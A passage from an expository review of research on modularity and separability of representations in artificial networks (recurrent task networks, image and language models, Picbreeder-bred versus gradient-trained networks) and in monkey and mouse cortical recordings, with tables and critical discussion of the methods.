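The smaller intended loss is 31 points and the larger unintended loss is 4 points, which gives an index of about 0.28 when calculated from the unrounded losses. Since guessing is right half the time, a network reduced to guessing on each task in turn would score only about 0.37, so the separation is about three quarters complete. But removing the residual block lowers accuracy on both tasks by 15 points, so they also depend on something they share. For these networks, permutations and rotations gave an index near zero at every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions.

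Saha and colleagues also trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks at once. They compared a task of responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with a task of reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus units, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh units, whose output ranges from −1 to 1.

| Way of choosing the blocks | Softplus units | Tanh units |
|---|---|---|
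| Units ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74 percent of the units had at least three times as much variance in one task as in the other. In the tanh network, only 30 percent did, and removing them impaired performance on both tasks. Learning a permutation to find a better assignment of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore has separate subspaces for the two tasks but no clearly separate units.

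The difference fits the argument by Dorrell and colleagues that rotating a code increases its energy use only because firing rates can't be negative. Tanh units can take negative values, so their code can rotate without using more energy. However, the training procedure Saha and colleagues describe includes no explicit penalty on activity, so something else about the two kinds of unit could be responsible.

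The maximum score is again below 1, because random answers are sometimes correct. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target on either side, so a random direction is right a fifth of the time. If networks start at just over 95 percent accuracy and one task at a time is reduced to random directions, the index would be a little over 0.75. The softplus network scores close to this, and the tanh network's best score is somewhat more than half of it.

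The invertible map scored slightly lower than the rotation in the softplus network, even though every rotation is also an invertible map. The training procedure evidently doesn't always find the best map, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

The separation disappeared when the tasks overlapped. Saha and colleagues paired the task of comparing two stimuli with a version that added a delay, and with another in which a cue determined which stimuli to compare. Even the best invertible map scored no higher than about 0.05 for either pair. We would expect this if the tasks use the same mechanism for the comparison, because removing it would damage both.

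### Content and style, grammar and meaning

For pretrained image and language models, Saha and colleagues used retrieval, which tests whether an input's nearest neighbours in a given block share the right property with it. They didn't remove anything from a running model, so their results show what information a block contains but not whether the model needs that block.

Their image experiments separated content from style. They repainted 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles and trained Q to bring pictures of the same scene together in one block and pictures in the same style together in another. The test set had 100 new scenes, each in the same 100 new styles, so each picture shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

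The style ratio compares how many of a picture's 99 nearest neighbours share its style in the style block and in the content block. The content ratio does the reverse for content. A ratio of 1 means that the blocks are no different in this respect. For Swin-Base, a transformer that processes images, the ratios were:

| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
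| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

No grouping of units that the method found separated content from style, but rotations separated them moderately well and invertible maps much better. The invertible map removed most of the style from the content block but left a good deal of content in the style block. A picture's nearest neighbour in the content block shared its style only 14 percent as often as its nearest neighbour in the style block did. Its nearest neighbour in the style block shared its content 69 percent as often as its nearest neighbour in the content block did.

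The three maps ranked in the same order in several other families of image models. The main exception was ResNets, older networks with connections that skip layers. Even with an invertible map, their ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets store style in a form that a linear map can't easily isolate.

In the language experiments, a syntax block had to match sentences with the same grammatical structure, and a meaning block had to match sentences with the same meaning. The syntax score is the syntax block's accuracy at finding grammatical matches minus the meaning block's, divided by the syntax block's accuracy. The meaning score is calculated the same way for paraphrases, with the blocks swapped. A score of 0 means the two blocks do equally well, and a score of 1 means only the intended block finds matches. The table lists the syntax score first, and both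 scores count only the nearest neighbour.

| Model | Permutation | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

These are small, old models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

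Shared words could explain part of the result. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often have many words in common, so the meaning block may partly encode vocabulary. They consider the syntax result more striking because grammatical matches rarely have the same word in the same position. But two of their examples, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Soldiers march through mud on their boots when retreating", share "through", "on their" and "when". A block that detected these small words could find many of the matches without representing the grammar of the whole sentence.

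### What follows from separability alone

There is a mathematical reason to expect invertible maps to succeed. Suppose colour and shape each have a linear readout, and the two weight vectors are not multiples of each other. Let the colour weights be the first row of a matrix Q and the shape weights the second, and fill the remaining rows with any directions that make Q invertible. Apart from the thresholds, the first two coordinates after applying Q are the colour score and the shape score. If we set the first coordinate to zero and map back, every input gets the same colour score and keeps its shape score. Setting the second coordinate to zero instead gives every input the same shape score and preserves its colour score.

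The skewed parallelogram passes this test perfectly, even though ordinary training on it found readouts that failed on the unseen red circle. Its points are (0, 0) for the blue triangle, (1, 0) for the red triangle, (−1, 1) for the blue circle and (0, 1) for the red circle. The sum x + y gives the colour and y gives the shape. Removing the colour coordinate moves each point to (−y, y), so both triangles land on (0, 0) and both circles on (−1, 1). Removing the shape coordinate moves each point to (x + y, 0), so both red items land on (1, 0) and both blue items on (0, 0).

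If colour and shape can both be read from the same representation, their readouts must also be independent, as this argument requires. Parallel colour and shape boundaries would create too few regions for the four combinations. Likewise, k two-valued concepts that combine freely need k independent readouts.

So if modularity only requires that some invertible map puts two fixed readouts on separate coordinates, every layer with joint readability is modular, even a lookup table. In the one-hot layout, the colour readout can have weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and the shape readout (1, −1, 1, −1). These weight vectors are perpendicular, so a rotation can put the readouts on separate coordinates, even though the code has no part shared by the red objects or by the circles.

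Limiting the condition number makes the test stricter. If two readouts meet at an angle θ, any map that makes them perpendicular must have a condition number of at least cot(θ/2), which is 1 for perpendicular readouts, 1.7 at 60 degrees, 11 at 10 degrees and 115 at 1 degree. A tight limit would therefore rule out readouts that overlap heavily. But some of the maps Saha and colleagues learned for images had condition numbers around 10,000, enough to separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. They report that successful separation didn't depend on such extreme values. Still, the scores for rotations are more informative, because a rotation has a condition number of 1 and can't change any angle.

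Removing blocks from a recurrent network adds much more, because the mathematical argument covers only readouts that are applied to a layer once. In a recurrent network, the altered activity feeds back through nonlinear units at every step, so the result can depend on directions that neither readout uses.

In the motion and colour networks, a standard regression method found one direction that accounted for 77 percent of the variation in motion evidence and another that accounted for 76 percent for colour. The two were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.03). But removing either direction throughout a trial changed accuracy by less than half a percent. The networks evidently didn't depend on those directions, even though a readout could recover the evidence from them. Producing a strong double dissociation between motion and colour required removing blocks of about 15 dimensions each. The result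 for recurrent networks therefore concerns how they compute, and knowing that both kinds of evidence could be read out wouldn't have been enough to predict it.

The controls rule out another explanation, that a flexible map can create a dissociation between any two things. In the motion and colour networks, learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Shuffling the content and style labels of the images also reduced the ratios to about 1.

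But shuffled labels don't test the independence argument, because no linear readout of a random label should work on new pictures. In another control, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from the digit it showed, and failed. This doesn't test the argument either, because the exact content determines the digit, so the two concepts can't combine freely. A stronger control would use two easily read concepts that combine freely but that the model is known to process with the same mechanism.

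The results for images and language are therefore good evidence that different properties have largely distinct directions, and that these directions are spread across many units. We don't yet know whether the models also process the properties separately. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the content block and checking whether the model can still judge texture but no longer recognise objects.

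### Correct outputs from disordered internals

A network can also give the right answers through a needlessly complicated set of mechanisms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms handle the same regularity, such as one mechanism for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. It is entangled if changing one function also changes others that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent factors apart. Kumar and colleagues say it should resemble a modular decomposition.

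Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. A small network draws each picture by taking a pixel's position as input and producing its colour. Since the inputs cover the whole picture, researchers can display any hidden unit's activity as a picture that shows everything the unit does.

One of the pictures that visitors bred was a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues built a second network with the same layers and types of unit, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw this skull. Its picture looked identical, but its units displayed irregular patches, and left-right symmetry appeared only in the output. In the bred network, that symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and distinct units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth.

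The two networks also responded differently to changes in their weights. Changing a single weight in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained copy, changing every weight tested distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the bred apple network, changing one weight moved only the stem, swinging it from side to side.

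Both skull networks get every pixel right, so the comparison isolates differences in how they are organised. It concerns whether concepts can be separated by intervening on the weights instead of the activity. A network can therefore have separate subspaces for two concepts and still have entangled weights, if changing any one weight disturbs both concepts.

Kumar and colleagues considered whether the disorder came from their unusual mixture of units, which includes sines and bell curves. They trained standard networks, whose units set negative sums to zero, and found similar disorder.

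Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained copy, like the rotated square, is well organised along directions that don't line up with its units. Redrawing each layer along its directions of greatest variance made the pictures only slightly more orderly. When they changed the weights along random directions, the bred network still produced meaningful variations and the copy still produced distortions.

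These tests don't exclude every hidden arrangement, because if a layer has many units and only a few meaningful directions, a random direction will almost certainly miss them. The copy may have to contain a meaningful direction. If its output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, the output weights define a direction along which the activity is as symmetrical as the picture, even if the individual units look disordered.

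Symmetry allows one comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If every unit in a layer has the same activity for a pixel and its mirror image, then so does every direction in that layer. If some units don't, no invertible map can make the whole layer symmetrical. So when one network's units are all symmetrical and another's are not, a change of axes can't remove the difference. But the second network could still have a symmetrical subspace.

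A more serious limitation is that each network learned only one picture, so training did not favor representing symmetry once instead of twice. In experiments by Uselis and colleagues, additive structure formed only when training covered a large share of the combinations. Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility that a network trained on many skulls would learn that all of them are symmetrical, but leave this for future work.

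The bred skull, in contrast, came from a long line of pictures that became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th iterations, before they looked anything like a skull, and later pictures inherited the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues think this order of discovery matters more than the use of evolution. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, with a Picbreeder image as its direct target, produced networks with more units and connections than the image's original network.

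They also argue that large language models show signs of the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 in all three attempts when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 answered both kinds of question correctly. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed to replace chosen words in a sentence.

These examples are weak evidence. Each rests on three attempts per question, and newer models have replaced all those involved. Separate mechanisms for pencils and chickens would explain GPT-3's error, but so would a single adding mechanism that sometimes receives the wrong numbers. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4's success doesn't prove its internals are unified, since the copied skull also looks perfect from the outside. That is true, but it means correct behaviour can't count against the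 hypothesis, so the evidence has to come from inside the models.

Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network tracked the board, but partly through narrow rules that applied only to particular squares rather than general rules of the game.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), who both helped write the original paper, test whether this kind of disorder causes practical problems. They start with networks that produce the same output but differ in organisation. They fine-tune each network on part of its input range until it fits a variation of the original pattern, fine-tune it back to the original on the same part, and repeat the cycle. They then measure forgetting by the error on the rest of the range.

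Lehman and Stanley ran this test on networks that compute y = |x| and networks that draw pictures. The unified networks were built by hand for the first task and taken from Picbreeder for the second. They forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch. Training new networks to match the unified representations also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the representation itself protects against it. But fine-tuning on an asymmetrical pattern, or on a slope too far from the current one, can still break a unified representation of |x|.

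The function y = |x| also allows us to separate the effects of fracture and entanglement. A unified network can compute it as

y = k · [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)],

with k = 1. If we train only k, using positive inputs, and move the slope from 1 to 2 and back, the negative side follows in both directions and ends where it started. A fractured network can store the slope twice:

y = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x).

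For positive inputs the second unit is inactive, so gradient descent changes a and leaves b at 1. This network doesn't forget either, because its two halves are separate modules. Forgetting requires entanglement, where the weights that fit the positive side also affect the negative side without keeping it symmetrical. Unlike this network, the unified network immediately applies a new slope learned on one side to the other, which helps if the new pattern is symmetrical and causes errors if it isn't.

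## What recordings from brains show

Neuroscientists developed both the argument from high dimension and the usual tests of transfer on recordings from monkeys. A brain could be modular at the level of anatomical regions or of single neurons, and regions could specialise even if the neurons inside each one mix everything. "Separable" here means either that linear readouts can produce most of the possible splits of an experiment's conditions into two groups, or that a readout for one concept transfers to conditions absent from its training data.

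### Context in three brain areas

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once without any signal. Each of the two sets of rules is a context, so the four images make eight conditions. After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong but did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen under the new rules, so they had evidently learned that the rules change together.

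A context readout fitted to all eight conditions might work only because the activity has enough dimensions. Bernardi and colleagues therefore tested whether a readout fitted to some conditions also works on others, which they call cross-condition generalisation. For example, they fitted the readout to the rewarded conditions and tested it on the unrewarded ones. They also calculated the parallelism score that Zeng and Wang later applied to language models. For this score, Bernardi and colleagues paired the conditions in whichever way made the context steps most nearly parallel.

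The coloured shapes show how parallelism and transfer differ. The upright square gets a perfect score on both. In the one-hot layout, the colour step for circles is perpendicular to the one for triangles, so the parallelism score is 0, and a readout fitted to the circles outputs zero for both triangles. The skewed parallelogram has a perfect parallelism score of 1, but a readout fitted to the circles labels both triangles red, and one fitted to the triangles labels both circles blue. Parallelism therefore tests for additive structure, while transfer also depends on the angles between concepts.

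The monkeys' neurons gave these results:

| Measure | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Anterior cingulate cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 629 | 414 | 335 |
| Average accuracy over all 35 equal splits, before the image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| The same, after the image | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Context readout transfers before the image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Context readout transfers after the image | Yes | No | Weakly at most |

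When eight conditions are laid out additively, with each of three concepts on its own axis, a linear readout can produce only seven of the 35 splits without error. Bernardi and colleagues tested whether such a layout could explain the data by simulating noisy additive codes with the same transfer scores as the real neurons. In every area, the real neurons had a higher average accuracy over the 35 splits than any of the 100 simulations. The populations were therefore additive enough for some concepts to transfer, but they also had extra dimensions that made other splits readable. Neurons that responded to only one variable weren't especially important for transfer, so the result doesn't depend on modularity at the level of single neurons.

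The recordings also showed that information can be readable without transferring. After the image appeared, a linear readout could identify the context from dorsolateral prefrontal activity about 90 percent of the time, but transfer accuracy was at chance.

Bernardi and colleagues report that transfer for context was worse on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary readout accuracy did not change significantly. This is weaker evidence for a role of geometry than it sounds, because the information about context may have weakened too. In the dorsolateral area, transfer fell by 0.069 and ordinary readout accuracy by 0.063, but the second estimate was about three times as uncertain.

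### Learning an exclusive-or

Those monkeys already knew their task, but Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two monkeys starting in the first training session. The monkeys saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). Each colour was rewarded with only one of the shapes, a different one for each colour (an exclusive-or rule). The monkeys only had to keep looking at the centre of the screen. As they learned, they looked away early more often when no reward was coming.

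The researchers used three numbers to describe how strongly each neuron responded to colour, to shape and to their exclusive-or, and compared the neurons with two models. Under random mixed selectivity, the three numbers are independent and equally variable. With enough neurons, the four colour-shape combinations form a regular tetrahedron, as in the one-hot layout. Under minimal selectivity, neurons respond only to the exclusive-or, so the four combinations collapse into two points, one for the rewarded combinations and one for the unrewarded ones.

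| Variable | Random mixed selectivity | Minimal selectivity | Recordings, first to last stage of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Readable, no transfer | Not readable | Became less readable |
| Shape | Readable, no transfer | Not readable | Became less readable |
| Exclusive-or | Readable, no transfer | Readable, transfers | Equally readable, transferred better |

At first, the neurons were statistically indistinguishable from the random model. By the last of four stages, they were clearly closer to the minimal model, though they still carried information about colour and shape. The average accuracy over all dichotomies also fell. Learning therefore favoured the one concept that mattered but made it harder to read out all the concepts together.

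Wójcik and colleagues prove that minimal selectivity gives the best readout of the exclusive-or for a given amount of firing. Under the range condition for modules, every concept must stay readable, whereas here the network can drop whatever the task doesn't need. In simulations, networks with a strong penalty on activity became minimally selective, and networks without the penalty stayed randomly mixed. But the researchers supplied the exclusive-or as an input, so the simulations don't show how a brain computes it.

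The exclusive-or also predicts the reward, so the neurons might have been signalling that a reward was coming. A second experiment avoided this problem by adding two colours, pink and khaki. Blue and pink went with one shape rule, and green and khaki went with the other. The researchers call this difference the context. They analysed neural activity while the monkeys could see only the colour, before anything predicted the reward.

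Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts for the old colours did not do so consistently for the new ones (correlation −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and context readouts fitted to one pair of colours transferred better to the other pair. Ordinary readout accuracy for context had not changed, so this is cleaner evidence of a change in geometry than the language-model experiments, where context also became easier to read out.

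These comparisons are between different neurons, because Wójcik and colleagues moved the electrodes at least 62.5 micrometres deeper before each session to find new cells. In the monkey with 17 sessions in the first experiment, the last recordings came from at least a millimetre deeper than the first, so depth could contribute to the apparent effect of learning. Depth would not easily explain the second experiment, where the neurons' responses first shifted back towards random mixing and then towards minimal selectivity again. The researchers also found a shift towards minimal selectivity in older recordings from four monkeys, made before and after training on a matching task in which both correct answers earned a reward.

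The fall in dimension seems to conflict with Rigotti and colleagues' finding that dimension collapsed when monkeys made mistakes. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their monkeys trained on one complete rule from the first day, and it never changed. Other experiments introduce a task in parts, or make information relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others, which makes that information useful to keep.

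### Clusters in the mouse cortex

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of similar neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. Their data came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories (*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*). Each mouse turned a wheel to move a picture from one side of a screen to the centre, and in each block of trials the picture appeared on one side 80 percent of the time. The preprint covers 13,733 neurons, and the version published in *Nature* in 2026 covers more than 14,000, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*.

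Posani and colleagues used a regression to measure how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, including the picture's side and contrast, the block, and the mouse's choice and whisker movements. This made each neuron a point in an eight-dimensional space, and they used a standard algorithm to sort the points into clusters. The silhouette score measures how much closer a neuron lies to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. A long, thin cloud of points can score well without containing any real groups, so the researchers compared each score with those of artificial neurons drawn from a single Gaussian distribution of the same shape.

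Only three regions were significantly more clustered than the artificial data: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and the upper-limb part of the primary somatosensory area. Regions further from the senses in the cortical hierarchy tended to be less clustered (rank correlation −0.63). The clusters in the visual area depended on block, whisker movement, contrast and choice, so even these were not modules for single concepts.

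This test covers fewer than half of the 43 cortical regions, because Posani and colleagues required at least 50 well-fitted neurons per region. In the visual and auditory groups, only the primary areas qualified, so the test does not show where clustering ends along those pathways. A negative result from few neurons is also weak evidence, because such tests quickly lose statistical power as the number of coding dimensions grows (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022, *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*).

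The researchers then measured dimension, using 16 conditions formed from four two-valued variables. Their first measure was the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one of the perpendicular axes that best describe the points. If the points vary equally along d axes and not at all along others, PR is d. It was higher in regions further up the hierarchy and lower in regions with stronger clustering.

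A formula explains the link. If neurons form k randomly placed clusters and the experiment has M conditions, the highest participation ratio to expect is

PR = M·k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²),

where σ is the spread inside a cluster relative to the spread between clusters. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters, this gives about 3, since each cluster acts like a single neuron. If the clusters are as wide as the distances between them (σ = 1), it gives 7.8. Loose clusters therefore limit dimension much less. Across regions, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.72.

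The second measure, the share of dichotomies that a linear readout can produce, was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region, clustered or not. But the test was lenient in two ways. The researchers first merged any conditions that a region's activity didn't distinguish, which left between five and 16. Five conditions can be divided as evenly as possible in only 10 ways, while 16 can be divided into equal halves in 6,435 ways. The researchers also counted a dichotomy as readable at 65 percent accuracy, so with 16 noiseless conditions a readout could put five on the wrong side and still pass.

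By contrast, if all 16 conditions have an additive layout, a linear readout can make only 52 of the 6,435 splits without error. The high scores show that a linear readout can get useful information about most splits from every region tested, but not that it can separate them cleanly or that the code is far from additive.

### How much depends on the task and the measure

The title of the *Nature* paper (given in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*) replaces "always high-dimensional" with "highly separable". The new wording fits the data better, because participation ratios were at most about 6, while 16 conditions allow up to 15. A representation can have a low participation ratio and still be fully separable. For example, raising and lowering the corners of the upright square by 0.3 gives a ratio of only 2.2, but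 every dichotomy is separable if there is no noise.

Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that many disputes over whether brain activity is high- or low-dimensional come from using one word for different quantities. His example is a recording of more than 100 grid cells, neurons that track a rat's position. Their activity mostly occupied about six dimensions, but within those it lay on a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut's. The six dimensions matter more for separability because a linear readout works in them, while the two-dimensional description is more useful for understanding what the cells encode.

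Perich adds that simple laboratory tasks limit how many dimensions neural activity can show. Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on which variables researchers use to describe the task, although that choice does not move any point in the representation space. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a neuron responding to both the size and the probability of a reward looks mixed but may encode only the value of an action.

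Studies using other tasks have reached different conclusions about whether neurons form clusters. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports significantly non-random groups of neurons in medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex. Brincat, Siegel and colleagues (2018) recorded from monkeys sorting stimuli into categories and found, in *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, that dimension fell towards prefrontal cortex, the opposite of the trend in mice. The species, task and measure all differ, so we can't tell which explains the opposite trends. Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the mouse study, told The Transmitter in *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that neurons might also respond differently in emotional, real-world situations.

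### Specialised regions with mixed neurons

Regions can specialise even when the neurons within each region have mixed responses. When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from several unclustered regions, they found clusters in the somatomotor group of regions and in the cortex as a whole. Pooling also adds neurons, which makes the test more sensitive, but the pooled prefrontal regions still showed no significant clusters. Regions with stronger anatomical connections also had more similar average responses. Lesion studies could therefore show that different regions serve different functions even if no region contains a separate group of neurons for each concept.

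Groups of neurons don't have to divide up the concepts, either. Kaufman and colleagues describe recordings from the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value, in which neurons formed clear clusters but every cluster carried information about every task variable.

A brain region can represent variables along separate directions without having separate neurons for each variable. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* describes recordings from five brain regions in monkeys that switched between related tasks. The study found that neurons in all five regions responded to several variables, while the same subspaces carried information that the tasks had in common. As in the rotated square, the subspaces were modular but the individual units were not. Like the other recordings here, these show where information is available and how it is arranged, but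 not whether the brain depends on those directions. Testing that would require changing activity along them while the animal performs the task.
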